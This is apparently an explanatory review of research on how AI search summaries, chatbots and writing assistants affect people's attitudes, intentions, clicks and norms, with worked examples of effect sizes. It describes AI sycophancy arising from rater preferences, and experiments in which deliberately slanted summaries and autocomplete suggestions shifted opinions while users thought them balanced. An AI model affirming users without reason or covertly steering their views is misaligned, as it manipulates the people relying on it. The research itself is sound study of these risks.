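# How everyday use of language models in search, writing and consumer apps changes behaviour, trust and norms

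## How people meet generated text and how its effects are measured

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and then writes replies, summaries and suggestions. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made LLMs familiar to the public. Companies have since built LLMs into search engines, email programs, word processors and apps for advice or companionship, so people now sometimes meet generated text (text that an LLM wrote, wholly or in part) without looking for it. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science study whether this contact changes what people believe, how they act, whom they trust and what they consider normal.

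Developers first train an LLM on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal settings until it predicts the next word well. This gives it fluent language and a great deal of information but no consistent style, so it will continue a rude forum post as readily as a polite letter. Its style comes mostly from later training. People compare two replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer, a second program learns to predict those preferences, and developers adjust the LLM until its replies earn higher predicted ratings. The LLM then produces more of what raters favour, such as a courteous tone, a tidy layout and a moderate stance on contested questions. Raters also tend to favour replies that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm users' views or actions without good reason. Developers also use written rules and ratings by other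 AI models, so human taste is not the only influence on how a chatbot sounds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that improvements in what AI systems can do increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Of those who used a chatbot at least weekly, 74.8% said they did not change its tone settings. The default tone a developer chooses therefore reaches most of the people who use the product.

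### Four routes of exposure

Exposure means any contact with generated text. Reading an AI summary takes the least effort, and people can do it without having wanted to use an LLM. For example, someone who types "how long does cooked rice keep" into Google gets a paragraph of advice, called an AI Overview, before any links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that search used to give users a ranked list from which they chose what to read and whom to trust, and that the overview puts one prose answer above that list.

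People also write with suggestions from LLMs. For example, an office worker begins a reply to a colleague, and the email program offers the rest of the sentence in grey. If the worker accepts it with a key press, the LLM's words go out under the worker's name.

In a conversation, a chatbot generates text in response to what the user tells it. For example, a man who has fallen out with his sister might describe the quarrel to ChatGPT and ask whether he should apologise. The chatbot has only his account of the quarrel, and if he dislikes the answer he can argue with it or ask again.

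Finally, people receive messages that someone else wrote with AI. For example, a landlord types a one-line request and gets a warm, well-organised letter about a rent increase to send to a tenant. The tenant has not used an AI product and may have no way of knowing that the landlord did, but the letter can still change the tenant's opinion of the landlord.

### The scale of exposure

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). A month later, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, compared that with 650 million a year earlier and noted that Alphabet gave no figure for daily use. The monthly total counts someone who opens the app once a month the same as someone who confides in it every night. The OpenAI and Gemini totals cannot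 be added because many people use both products.

Generated text reaches even more people through search. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion users by May 2026. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Sundar Pichai (2026), who runs Google, told investors that AI Mode, the conversational form of Google search, had passed a billion monthly users. He also said that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience, which makes reading a summary less distinct from conversing with a chatbot.

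Company totals don't count the generated text that people receive from others. YouGov asked members of the public whether they had ever read a news article that they believed was at least partly written by AI. Of those asked, 26% thought they had and 54% were not sure. These answers measure what people suspect, so actual exposure could be much higher or somewhat lower.

Use is also uneven. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues put adoption above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Even within one country, estimates vary with the question and the sample. In the UK, Enock and Margetts found that 92.7% of their sample had used an LLM at least once and about 68% used one weekly. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a survey for the BBC, put those figures at 58% and 35%. The 2025/26 survey by DSIT, the government's science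 and technology department, found that 56% of adults had used AI that generates text or speech in the previous three months. The newest figures are from the communications regulator, Ofcom, whose *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (November 2026) reports that two thirds of adults use them too.

Recruitment probably explains much of the gap between 68% and 35%. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies. They balanced the sample by age, gender and region, but 59% of respondents had a university degree and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good. They warn that their rates of use are unlikely to represent the UK as a whole. The same caution applies to experiments on generated text, many of which recruit through the same kind of website.

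The survey is a better guide to what users do with LLMs. Among weekly users, 64% very often used them for practical tasks such as producing text or looking up facts. Some 31% used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, 25% for deep conversation and 14% for role-play. Across the whole sample, 63% to 71% of respondents, depending on the topic, trusted LLMs at least somewhat for information about elections, health, legal matters, public services and climate change, and 38% did so for relationship advice. On most topics, respondents trusted LLMs less than experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers and television, and much more than social media.

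### What the studies measure

Trust figures measure an attitude, or a person's evaluation of something. Studies of generated text also measure intentions, behaviour and perceived norms, and much confusion comes from mistaking a result about one of these four for a result about another.

The man who quarrelled with his sister could show a change in attitude, intention, behaviour or perceived norms. His attitude is how far he thinks he was in the right, his intention is whether he plans to apologise, and his behaviour is whether he rings her. A perceived norm is a belief about what other people do or approve of. He holds a descriptive norm if he believes that most people in his position would refuse to apologise, and an injunctive norm if he believes that most people would approve of his refusing.

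A man who has fallen out with his sister could come away from a chatbot surer that he was right, and still ring her because their mother's birthday is on Sunday. He could also sincerely plan to ring and never do it. People's plans depend on habit, cost and other people's demands as well as on their attitudes, and carrying out a plan takes an occasion and some effort. Experimenters still often measure only attitudes and intentions, because a questionnaire takes minutes and a reconciliation may take months.

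Behaviour can also change without a change in attitude. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records from March 2025 and found that people were less likely to click on a result, and more likely to end their session, when an AI Overview appeared. Browsing records do not show whether people believed the overview. They may have trusted it completely or found it good enough for a question that did not matter much. Enock and Margetts make a similar point about their own results, suggesting that people may choose a source they trust enough and can reach at once over one they trust more.

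Perceived norms can also change separately from personal attitudes. Someone might conclude that most people now send AI-written condolence notes, yet still find the practice distasteful. Her belief that it is common could change her behaviour, for instance by making her less willing to object when a colleague sends one.

### Random assignment and the choice of comparison

Regular users in the UK survey trusted LLMs more than other respondents did. After Enock and Margetts adjusted for age, gender, education and political orientation, regular users' odds of trusting LLMs (the share who trust divided by the share who do not) were 3.3 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the topic. Using chatbots may make people trust them, but people who already trust chatbots also have more reason to use them, and a general liking for new technology could produce both the use and the trust. A survey that questions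 each person once cannot separate these explanations.

Browsing data can also mislead, because Google shows AI Overviews more often for long searches and for questions. People who see an overview were therefore often looking for something different from people who do not. Researchers can adjust for the length and wording of a search, but not for motives that the data don't record.

Random assignment lets chance, rather than the participants, decide who sees generated text. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, enthusiasm for technology and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If their answers differ afterwards by more than chance would readily produce, the exposure is the likely cause. This conclusion is weaker if many more people drop out of one group than the other. Experiments are also less realistic, since a participant who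 must talk to a chatbot for ten minutes may react differently from someone who chooses to use one.

The result also depends on what the other group does instead. Imagine an experiment on a chatbot that argues for a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city centre. Participants then rate their support for the charge from 0 to 100, and the averages come out like this:

| What participants did | Average support |
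|---|---|
| Used no AI | 50 |
| Talked to a neutral chatbot that explained the charge | 54 |
| Talked to the chatbot that argued for the charge | 58 |
| Talked to a person who made the same arguments | 58 |

Compared with no AI, the persuasive chatbot raised support by 8 points. The neutral chatbot raised it by 4, which indicates that part of the rise comes from learning about the charge and thinking it over. The persuasive chatbot's slant added the other 4 points. The persuasive chatbot and the human had the same effect, so the arguments persuaded people and it made no difference that a machine delivered them. These comparisons are all correct but measure different things, and a headline that a chatbot "changed people's minds" could be based on any of them.

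The choices researchers make after collecting their data can make random variation look like a finding. Suppose a team measures twenty unrelated outcomes, none of which the chatbot affects, and applies the usual test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the team reports only that outcome, it will look like a real effect. In a preregistered experiment, researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, so readers can check whether the published result is the one they set out to test. Preregistration does not fix an unrepresentative sample or a badly worded question.

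### What an effect size means

Experiments use different scales, and a 5-point shift could be large on one and trivial on another. Researchers therefore often divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. The result is the effect size d:

d = (average of the exposed group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

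If the standard deviation in the congestion-charge experiment were 25 points, the persuasive chatbot's effect would be d = 0.32 against no AI, 0.16 against the neutral chatbot and 0 against the human. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following the psychologist Jacob Cohen.

On that scale, d = 0.2 is a difference of 5 points. If the two groups' answers form identical bell-shaped curves set 5 points apart, the curves overlap by 92%, so it would be very hard to tell from a single answer which group a participant was in. About 58% of the exposed group score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the exposure had no effect. If one person is picked at random from each group, the exposed person has the higher score 56% of the time.

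| d | Overlap of the two curves | Exposed people above the comparison group's average | Chance that a random exposed person scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 58% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 69% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 79% | 71% |

Small differences in the average can matter near a threshold. If people vote for the charge whenever their support is above 50, and the comparison group splits evenly, an effect of d = 0.2 would give the charge a 58% majority in the exposed group. An extreme view held by only 2.3% of the comparison group would be held by 3.6% of the exposed group, which is a smaller change in absolute terms but a larger one in proportion. Some researchers argue from such arithmetic that small effects add up across a billion users, but an experiment on individuals cannot settle that claim about society.

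The average also does not show how the effect varies between people. A shift of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest did not move. The second pattern would be much more worrying for advice on a family quarrel or a medical symptom, but readers cannot distinguish it from the first using d alone.

Small effects are also hard to detect. An experimenter needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.2 with the usual significance test. With 50 in each group, the chance drops to roughly one in six. In groups of that size, an estimate has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so an experiment that detects the effect will overestimate it by a factor of about two or more.

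## AI summaries in search results

Suppose someone types "what should I know about raw milk" into a search engine. An ordinary results page lists links with conflicting headlines, such as one warning of E. coli and another suggesting that farm milk protects children from allergies, so the reader sees the disagreement before opening any of them. An AI summary puts a few paragraphs of prose above those links, which may or may not include the disagreement.

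The search system picks sources, and an LLM condenses them into a summary that appears first on the page. The summary's wording frames the result in a particular way.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study of 55,393 trending searches run through Google in March and April 2026, found that 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. The cited sites were on average more credible than those on the first page.

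The choice of sources also varies between products. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real Google searches, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, to five systems: ordinary Google search, Google's AI Overviews, OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini with and without web access, and the AI search engine Perplexity running the model Grok. They compared the 100 websites that each system cited most. The overlap with ordinary Google results was 68% for AI Overviews but 25% for GPT with web access. Social media and forums supplied 13.4% of the sources in ordinary results, 8.5% in AI Overviews and 0.1% in GPT's answers. People who ask different products the same question may therefore read answers based on different sources, with no easy way to notice.

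Huang and colleagues split a sample of AI search summaries into single factual statements and estimated how much each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, support from Wikipedia pages was 5.4 percentage points above the average for cited sources, while support from forums and social media was 22.1 points below it. An overview can therefore cite a Reddit thread but draw very little from it.

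AI Overviews also used fewer tentative words. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 1.0% of their text, compared with 1.5% of GPT's answers with web access and 2.5% without it. Words of certainty were rarer too, but by a smaller proportion, so the balance shifted towards confidence. The study compared the overviews with another LLM's answers, not with the pages they cited, so it does not establish that overviews remove doubts their sources expressed. It also did not test whether readers notice or care.

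*Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that about 11% of the statements it checked had no support in the cited pages. A summary can also mislead by leaving out important facts, even when every statement in it is accurate. For example, a paragraph about the benefits of raw milk could have a source for every claim and still not mention the risk of E. coli.

### Why the first position matters

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information when making a judgement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, reporting that people who had just seen a high number gave higher estimates of an unrelated quantity. Similarly, someone who has just read that raw milk strengthens the immune system may judge a headline about E. coli from that starting point. Primacy is a related tendency to remember best what came first and to base decisions on it. A week later,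 the same reader may remember the claim about the immune system but not the headline.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of reading order, using Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. In this preregistered experiment, 278 Americans rated four products, including a camera and a dog lead. They rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or a set of four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers edited Amazon's summaries so that each was wholly positive or wholly negative.

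The AI summary moved ratings in its own direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. Customer reviews had about the same influence in either position, so even when the summary came first, reviews from four buyers who disagreed with it still moved ratings. Participants ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes moved their ratings more. However, participants had to commit to a rating at every stage, which shoppers do not do, and this may have made their first impressions harder to change.

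### An experiment on four health topics

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of summaries on a search page, reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They recruited 2,004 American adults through Prolific in April 2025, matched the sample to the population on age, sex and political affiliation, and preregistered their two main hypotheses. Each group had about 400 people, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2.

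Each participant looked at a mock results page on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. One group saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, placed at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's model GPT-4o had written it from the same twelve results, with instructions to stress either the benefits or the harms. The summary added no new information, so any effect had to come from selection, repetition and prominence.

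Participants then rated the practice (from bad to good, for instance), said how likely they were to take it up, and gave their view of a related policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk. The table gives the effects as d. Positive numbers are shifts towards the summary's stance, and an asterisk marks statistically significant results.

| Outcome | Benefit summary against none | Harm summary against none | Benefit summary, top against middle | Harm summary, top against middle |
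|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the practice | 0.25* | 0.27* | 0.10 | 0.17* |
| Intention to do it | 0.09 | 0.21* | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Support for the policy | 0.04 | 0.23* | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Attitudes shifted by about d = 0.25 whichever position the summary supported. That is a little under 0.4 points on a six-point scale, and would put roughly 60% of people who read a benefit summary above the comparison group's average.

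The results for intentions and policy are less consistent. Xu and colleagues report that summaries influenced both, and their main test, which combined the two kinds of summary, supports this, although the analysis departed slightly from the preregistered plan. Taken separately, only the harm summaries had a detectable effect, but the differences between the effects of the two kinds were small enough that they could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether warnings influence these outcomes more than reassurance does.

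The summary's position on the page affected attitudes but had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. Judging from the figures, a summary in the middle of the page had roughly half to two thirds as much influence on attitudes as one at the top. Anchoring can explain the extra influence of the top position, but most of the effect seems to come from simply having a one-sided summary on the page.

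Benefit summaries changed attitudes and intentions more among people who knew little about the topic. Familiarity made no clear difference to the effect of harm summaries. Among participants who trusted AI more, benefit summaries had a larger effect on attitudes and intentions, and harm summaries had a larger effect on intentions and policy support. These analyses were exploratory, and participants answered the questions on familiarity and trust after they had seen the page. Being persuaded by a summary could therefore have raised their trust in AI, rather than trust making them easier to persuade.

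The main result is also limited because no group read a balanced summary or one written by a person. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a slanted summary, and the whole effect can't be attributed to AI. It also provides little evidence of how slanted real overviews are, since GPT-4o was instructed to leave one side out. Participants typically finished the whole study in under five minutes and answered the questions straight after reading the page, so it is unknown whether the shift lasted even a few hours.

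### Fewer visits to the sources

The links in that experiment did not work. In daily life, a reader who doubts a summary can open the pages it links to, so the summary's influence depends partly on how many people open them.

Few people click on the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a study of 900 American adults' browsing records from March 2025. They clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an overview. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without.

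People who see an overview are often looking for something different from people who don't, so these differences do not show that overviews keep people from clicking. Someone who asks how many ounces make a pound would probably click on nothing with or without an overview, while someone who types the name of a bank wants the bank's website. The researchers still found a gap after adjusting for the length and grammar of each search and for how often each person generally clicks, but these adjustments only partly solve the problem. They also collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so they may have misjudged which searches had shown an overview.

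*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. Another 396 searched Google as usual. The extension also recorded when it had deleted an overview, so the researchers could compare searches that showed an overview with searches that would have shown one.

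On searches that triggered an AI overview, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 unpaid links to outside websites per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 for people whose overview had been removed. With the overview, 72% of searches led to no such click, compared with 54% without it. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8%.

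Over 95% of participants in both groups either noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure. Participants with overviews found information no easier to get, and rated their results no better, than participants without them. This is surprising because convenience is the feature's main selling point, but a survey at the end of two weeks may not detect a few seconds saved on each search.

Overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. There, they cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Agarwal and Sen point out that they did not randomise the position, and Google may place overviews lower for searches in which people want a particular website anyway. In the health experiment, which did randomise placement, a summary in the middle of the page still changed people's opinions.

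A third group of 295 people had all their searches redirected to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Those who kept using it clicked on far fewer outside links than the people using ordinary search. But so many others removed the extension or found ways around it that the comparison is only suggestive.

It is also hard to tell from clicks whether a reader is satisfied. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* that a reader who opens a page after an AI summary and stays there may have found the summary inadequate, or may have found it so interesting that she wanted more. Someone who clicks on nothing may be satisfied or may have given up. The experiment does establish that overviews replace visits to other websites. Those websites lose readers and advertising income, and Wikipedia could lose contributors, because it finds its volunteer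 writers among its readers. People who search also have fewer chances to discover what the summary left out.

### How many searches have a summary

The browsing study found an AI Overview on 18% of searches in March 2025, and Agarwal and Sen found one on 42% in early 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives July 2026 estimates of about 43% and 48% from Similarweb and Semrush, two companies that track web use.

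Some newer figures are much higher. *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) reports that in September the marketing-software company Ahrefs found overviews on American desktop pages for 73.3% of search terms that include a brand name and 78.3% of other terms. But Ahrefs counts pages its own software collects rather than searches people make, so a rarely typed phrase can count as much as a common one. A little under half is the better estimate for American searches in mid-2026, and the share has probably risen since. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode accounted for another 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October data.

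These averages combine kinds of search with very different rates. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that 64.7% of trending searches phrased as questions produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of other trending searches. People who type whole questions therefore see generated text far more often than people who type two keywords. Searches on politically sensitive topics produced overviews much less often, at least in the spring of 2026, and Google does not publish its rules for withholding them.

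### A voting reform, and the older problem of rankings

Ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one, is not a sensitive political issue, and many people have no settled opinion on it. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preregistered experiment published in August, randomly assigned participants to an AI-supported search that returned information either for or against the reform, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes to the reform, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own. The experiment measured the difference in attitudes between the two slants, so it does not show how far either one moved people from their original views.

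People who had already come across ranked-choice voting changed their views less, which fits the finding that benefit summaries worked best on unfamiliar health topics. People with more prior trust in AI were less susceptible to slanted information in the voting experiment but more susceptible in the health experiment. The voting experiment also measured belief in the "machine heuristic", roughly the assumption that machines are more accurate and objective than people, and found that this belief made participants easier to sway. Perhaps a single question about trust mixes this assumption with something more like experience of what AI does well and badly, but the two studies are too different to settle this.

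A sceptic could reply that none of this is new, because search engines have always determined what people read first. There is good evidence for that. In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments in which undecided voters used a mock search engine to read about candidates. Everyone could reach the same web pages, and only the order differed. Rankings that favoured one candidate shifted voters' preferences by 20% or more, and many participants showed no sign of noticing the bias. Epstein and Robertson called this the search engine manipulation effect. Google had also been placing extracts from web pages among its links for more than a decade before it introduced AI Overviews.

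A results page without a summary is not neutral, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. The health experiment partly did so by showing the same twelve results in random order to participants with and without a summary, so the summary's influence was in addition to that of the results. But the order was random rather than slanted, and none of these experiments compared a slanted ranking with a slanted summary, so it is unknown which has more influence on opinion. Nor did any of them test a balanced summary above a slanted list, where it might well help readers.

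Omissions are harder to notice in a summary than in a ranking, though. A ranking mostly steers people towards some pages and away from others, but anyone who scrolls down can still see the headlines of the neglected pages. A summary can leave things out within a sentence, and the reader has to compare it with its sources to notice. In the browsing study, people opened one of those sources in about one visit in a hundred.

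## Writing suggestions that change the writer's opinion

A writing suggestion is harder to recognise as someone else's text than a search summary, because it appears inside a sentence that the user has already begun. Suppose a school governor is answering a consultation on standardised tests. She types "I think these tests are" and stops to think, and the words "a fair way to compare pupils from different schools" appear in grey at the cursor. She can change them, type on until they disappear, or accept them with a key press, in which case they reach the consultation as her opinion.

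Researchers call this co-writing. Its influence differs from ordinary persuasion because nobody presents the writer with an argument. If a campaigner urged the governor to support more testing, she could weigh the case and probably guess the campaigner's motive. A suggestion only continues a thought she already seems to be having. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

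A tool that supplies words will obviously affect what the governor sends. The experimenters were mainly looking for a less obvious effect, whether she would think better of standardised tests after closing the document.

### From restaurant reviews to public issues

Earlier studies had found that skewed suggestions could influence people's reviews of films and restaurants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested such suggestions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans, recruited through Prolific, to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The other two had a writing assistant that ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. The software added a hidden instruction to each participant's text, to explain why social media is good (for one group) or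 bad (for the other). Participants saw only the resulting suggestions, in grey text.

The assistants changed the posts a good deal. A separate panel of 500 people labelled the sentences, and the odds that a sentence took the assistant's side were about twice as high as in posts written unaided. The effect on whole posts was d = 0.5. Some participants did save themselves effort, since the quickest writers favoured the assistant's side most. But on average people typed 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Even those who spent four to six minutes, plenty of time to write five sentences, favoured the assistant's side by d = 0.34.

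Participants' opinions shifted less than their writing did. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinions in the other direction (d = 0.19). Both effects are close in size to that of a one-sided search summary on health attitudes. Because the two assistants moved opinions in opposite directions, their slant must be responsible, not simply the use of an assistant.

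Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their prior opinions only after the task, because people who have just stated a view tend to stick to it. Even these recollections were shifted towards the assistant's side, by 14% of a standard deviation. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups valid, but the researchers could not measure how any individual's opinion had changed.

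### Five more issues

The same laboratory filled that gap with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 participants, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on the use of standardised tests in education (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group had no assistant but first read a fixed list of AI-written arguments for testing. Everyone then rated their view of testing in a survey that also covered unrelated topics, to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

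Survey answers ranged from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 for "not sure". According to Dolan, the assistant shifted people's answers nearly half a point towards its position, compared with people who wrote unaided. If the standard deviation was about 1.2 points, which would be typical for such a question, the effect size was about d = 0.4, somewhat larger than in the social media experiment. The fixed list of arguments shifted answers less than the assistant did.

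In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each participant then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. The assistant now ran on GPT-4. Its suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on felons' voting rights and fracking, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. For example, when one participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested text saying that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment.

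People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier position towards its side, while people who wrote unaided did not move. Writing an essay on the death penalty is therefore unlikely to push opinion in a particular direction by itself. The choice of issues also matters, since many Americans made up their minds about the death penalty long ago, whereas Jakesch and colleagues had picked social media partly because few people have entrenched views on it.

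### Noticing the slant, and hearing about it

About three quarters of people given the biased assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the social media experiment, only 10% of participants whose views matched the assistant's bias noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those whose views conflicted with the bias, 30% noticed, but more than half still found the suggestions balanced.

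A writer is unlikely to notice the slant, because she judges one suggestion at a time and each may be reasonable. The slant comes from the arguments that are left out. For example, a writing tool might correctly suggest that standardised tests make it easier to compare schools, but never mention the weeks that pupils spend rehearsing for them.

The researchers expected a warning to help, because people warned in advance about misinformation are often less inclined to believe it. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and others right after it. Neither warning measurably reduced the shift in opinion, a result Naaman also describes in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

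The warnings' failure is striking, but the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. If the 1,097 participants were divided equally into four groups (no assistant, or an assistant with no warning, an early warning or a late warning), each group had about 270 people. With groups of that size, the researchers would probably not have detected a warning that reduced the effect by a quarter. The result is still good evidence that a general notice does not make a slanted assistant harmless. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the study, wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to the suggestion, while the writer is deciding what to do with it.

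A simpler reason for the failure may be that someone who knows only that her assistant's suggestions favour testing has no specific claim to reject, as she would if warned about a false story. She also still has to think of the missing arguments herself.

### Why the opinion follows the words

Psychologists had theories about this long before AI assistants existed. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, from 1957, holds that people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour and attitudes conflict, and often relieve the discomfort by changing the attitude. A governor who dislikes tests but has just praised them in writing could feel better by deciding that they are not so bad. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done, as an onlooker would, even if they feel no discomfort. A governor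 who was unsure about tests would reread her answer and conclude that she must be in favour.

The assistant's arguments may also keep writers from thinking of their own. When the governor paused to think, she might have remembered her nephew crying over a practice paper, but she read the grey suggestion instead. When she later gives her opinion in a survey, the case for testing comes to mind first.

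The best test of the older theories did not involve AI. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, had students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries write arguments for an unwelcome policy, such as a rise in tuition fees. Some students were told that the task was entirely up to them, and others were simply told to write. Dissonance theory predicts more attitude change in the first group, because those students can't explain their essays by saying they had to write them. Students in that group did feel freer, but their attitudes were no different from those of the second group (d = −0.03). This result is also a problem for self-perception theory, since an order explains an essay as well to an onlooker as it does to the writer.

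However, students who wrote for the policy ended up more favourable to it than students who wrote on a neutral subject (d = 0.26). Writing arguments for one side therefore seems to shift opinion whether or not the writer feels responsible for them. This fits the idea that people more easily recall arguments they have just produced. Dissonance could still have played a part, because both groups that argued for the policy reported feeling more conflicted than the neutral group.

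Conflict is harder to find among people who write with an assistant. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people immediately after a similar social media task. They played back a recording of each writing session and paused it to ask what the person had been thinking. Most had accepted suggestions because they agreed with them, or at least did not disagree. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted one criticism after another because they "weren't wrong". Another said of the interruption, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Nearly all felt in control throughout because they could delete anything.

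Bhat and colleagues then reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Participants with an assistant took 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for roughly 110 seconds of a four-minute task. The researchers calculated from the pauses of people who wrote unaided that suggestions would have been visible to that group for 72 seconds, so the assistant seems to have added at least 37 seconds of reading. The interviews suggest that participants would otherwise have spent that time thinking up their own points.

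The suggestions also affected which topics people wrote about. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the posts in that group, the latter well above the share when people wrote unaided. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 65% higher odds of mentioning it in words they typed themselves. Part of that link arises because someone who has begun a sentence about addiction will naturally get a suggestion about it. But participants were assigned to assistants at random, so the suggestions caused the difference in topics between the groups.

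The fixed list of arguments offered similar content but had less effect than the assistant's suggestions, which counts against the idea that the assistant merely informed people. An early version of the paper by Williams-Ceci and colleagues attributed the gap partly to people writing the biased views themselves. The published abstract concludes only that having the arguments more readily in mind cannot be the whole explanation. Even that may be slightly too strong, because participants read the list once, before they began writing, and could have forgotten most of it within a few sentences, while the suggestions appeared whenever they paused.

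On balance, crowding out has the most support and dissonance the least. Self-perception remains possible, particularly for people who started without a firm view. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. Repeating them with the suggestions shown as usual but the accept key disabled would help separate the effect of reading the suggestions from the effect of adopting them.

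### People who accepted nothing

About 30% of participants in the standardised testing experiment accepted no suggested text, and both Dolan and Scientific American report that these people's opinions shifted too. If so, people don't have to accept a suggestion for it to change their opinion. Williams-Ceci's own description, that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", is less definite. It could mean either that the researchers analysed those participants separately or that they included them in the overall average.

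Suppose the average shift was 0.45 points. Everyone could have moved by 0.45, or the 30% who accepted no suggestions could have stayed where they were while the other 70% moved by 0.64. The average therefore can't show that people who accepted no suggestions changed their opinions.

A separate analysis of the people who refused every suggestion would be fairly persuasive if it did show a shift towards testing. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so this group in the testing experiment probably included a disproportionate number of opponents of testing. Their presence would make the group look less favourable to testing, and a shift towards testing would have to outweigh that effect.

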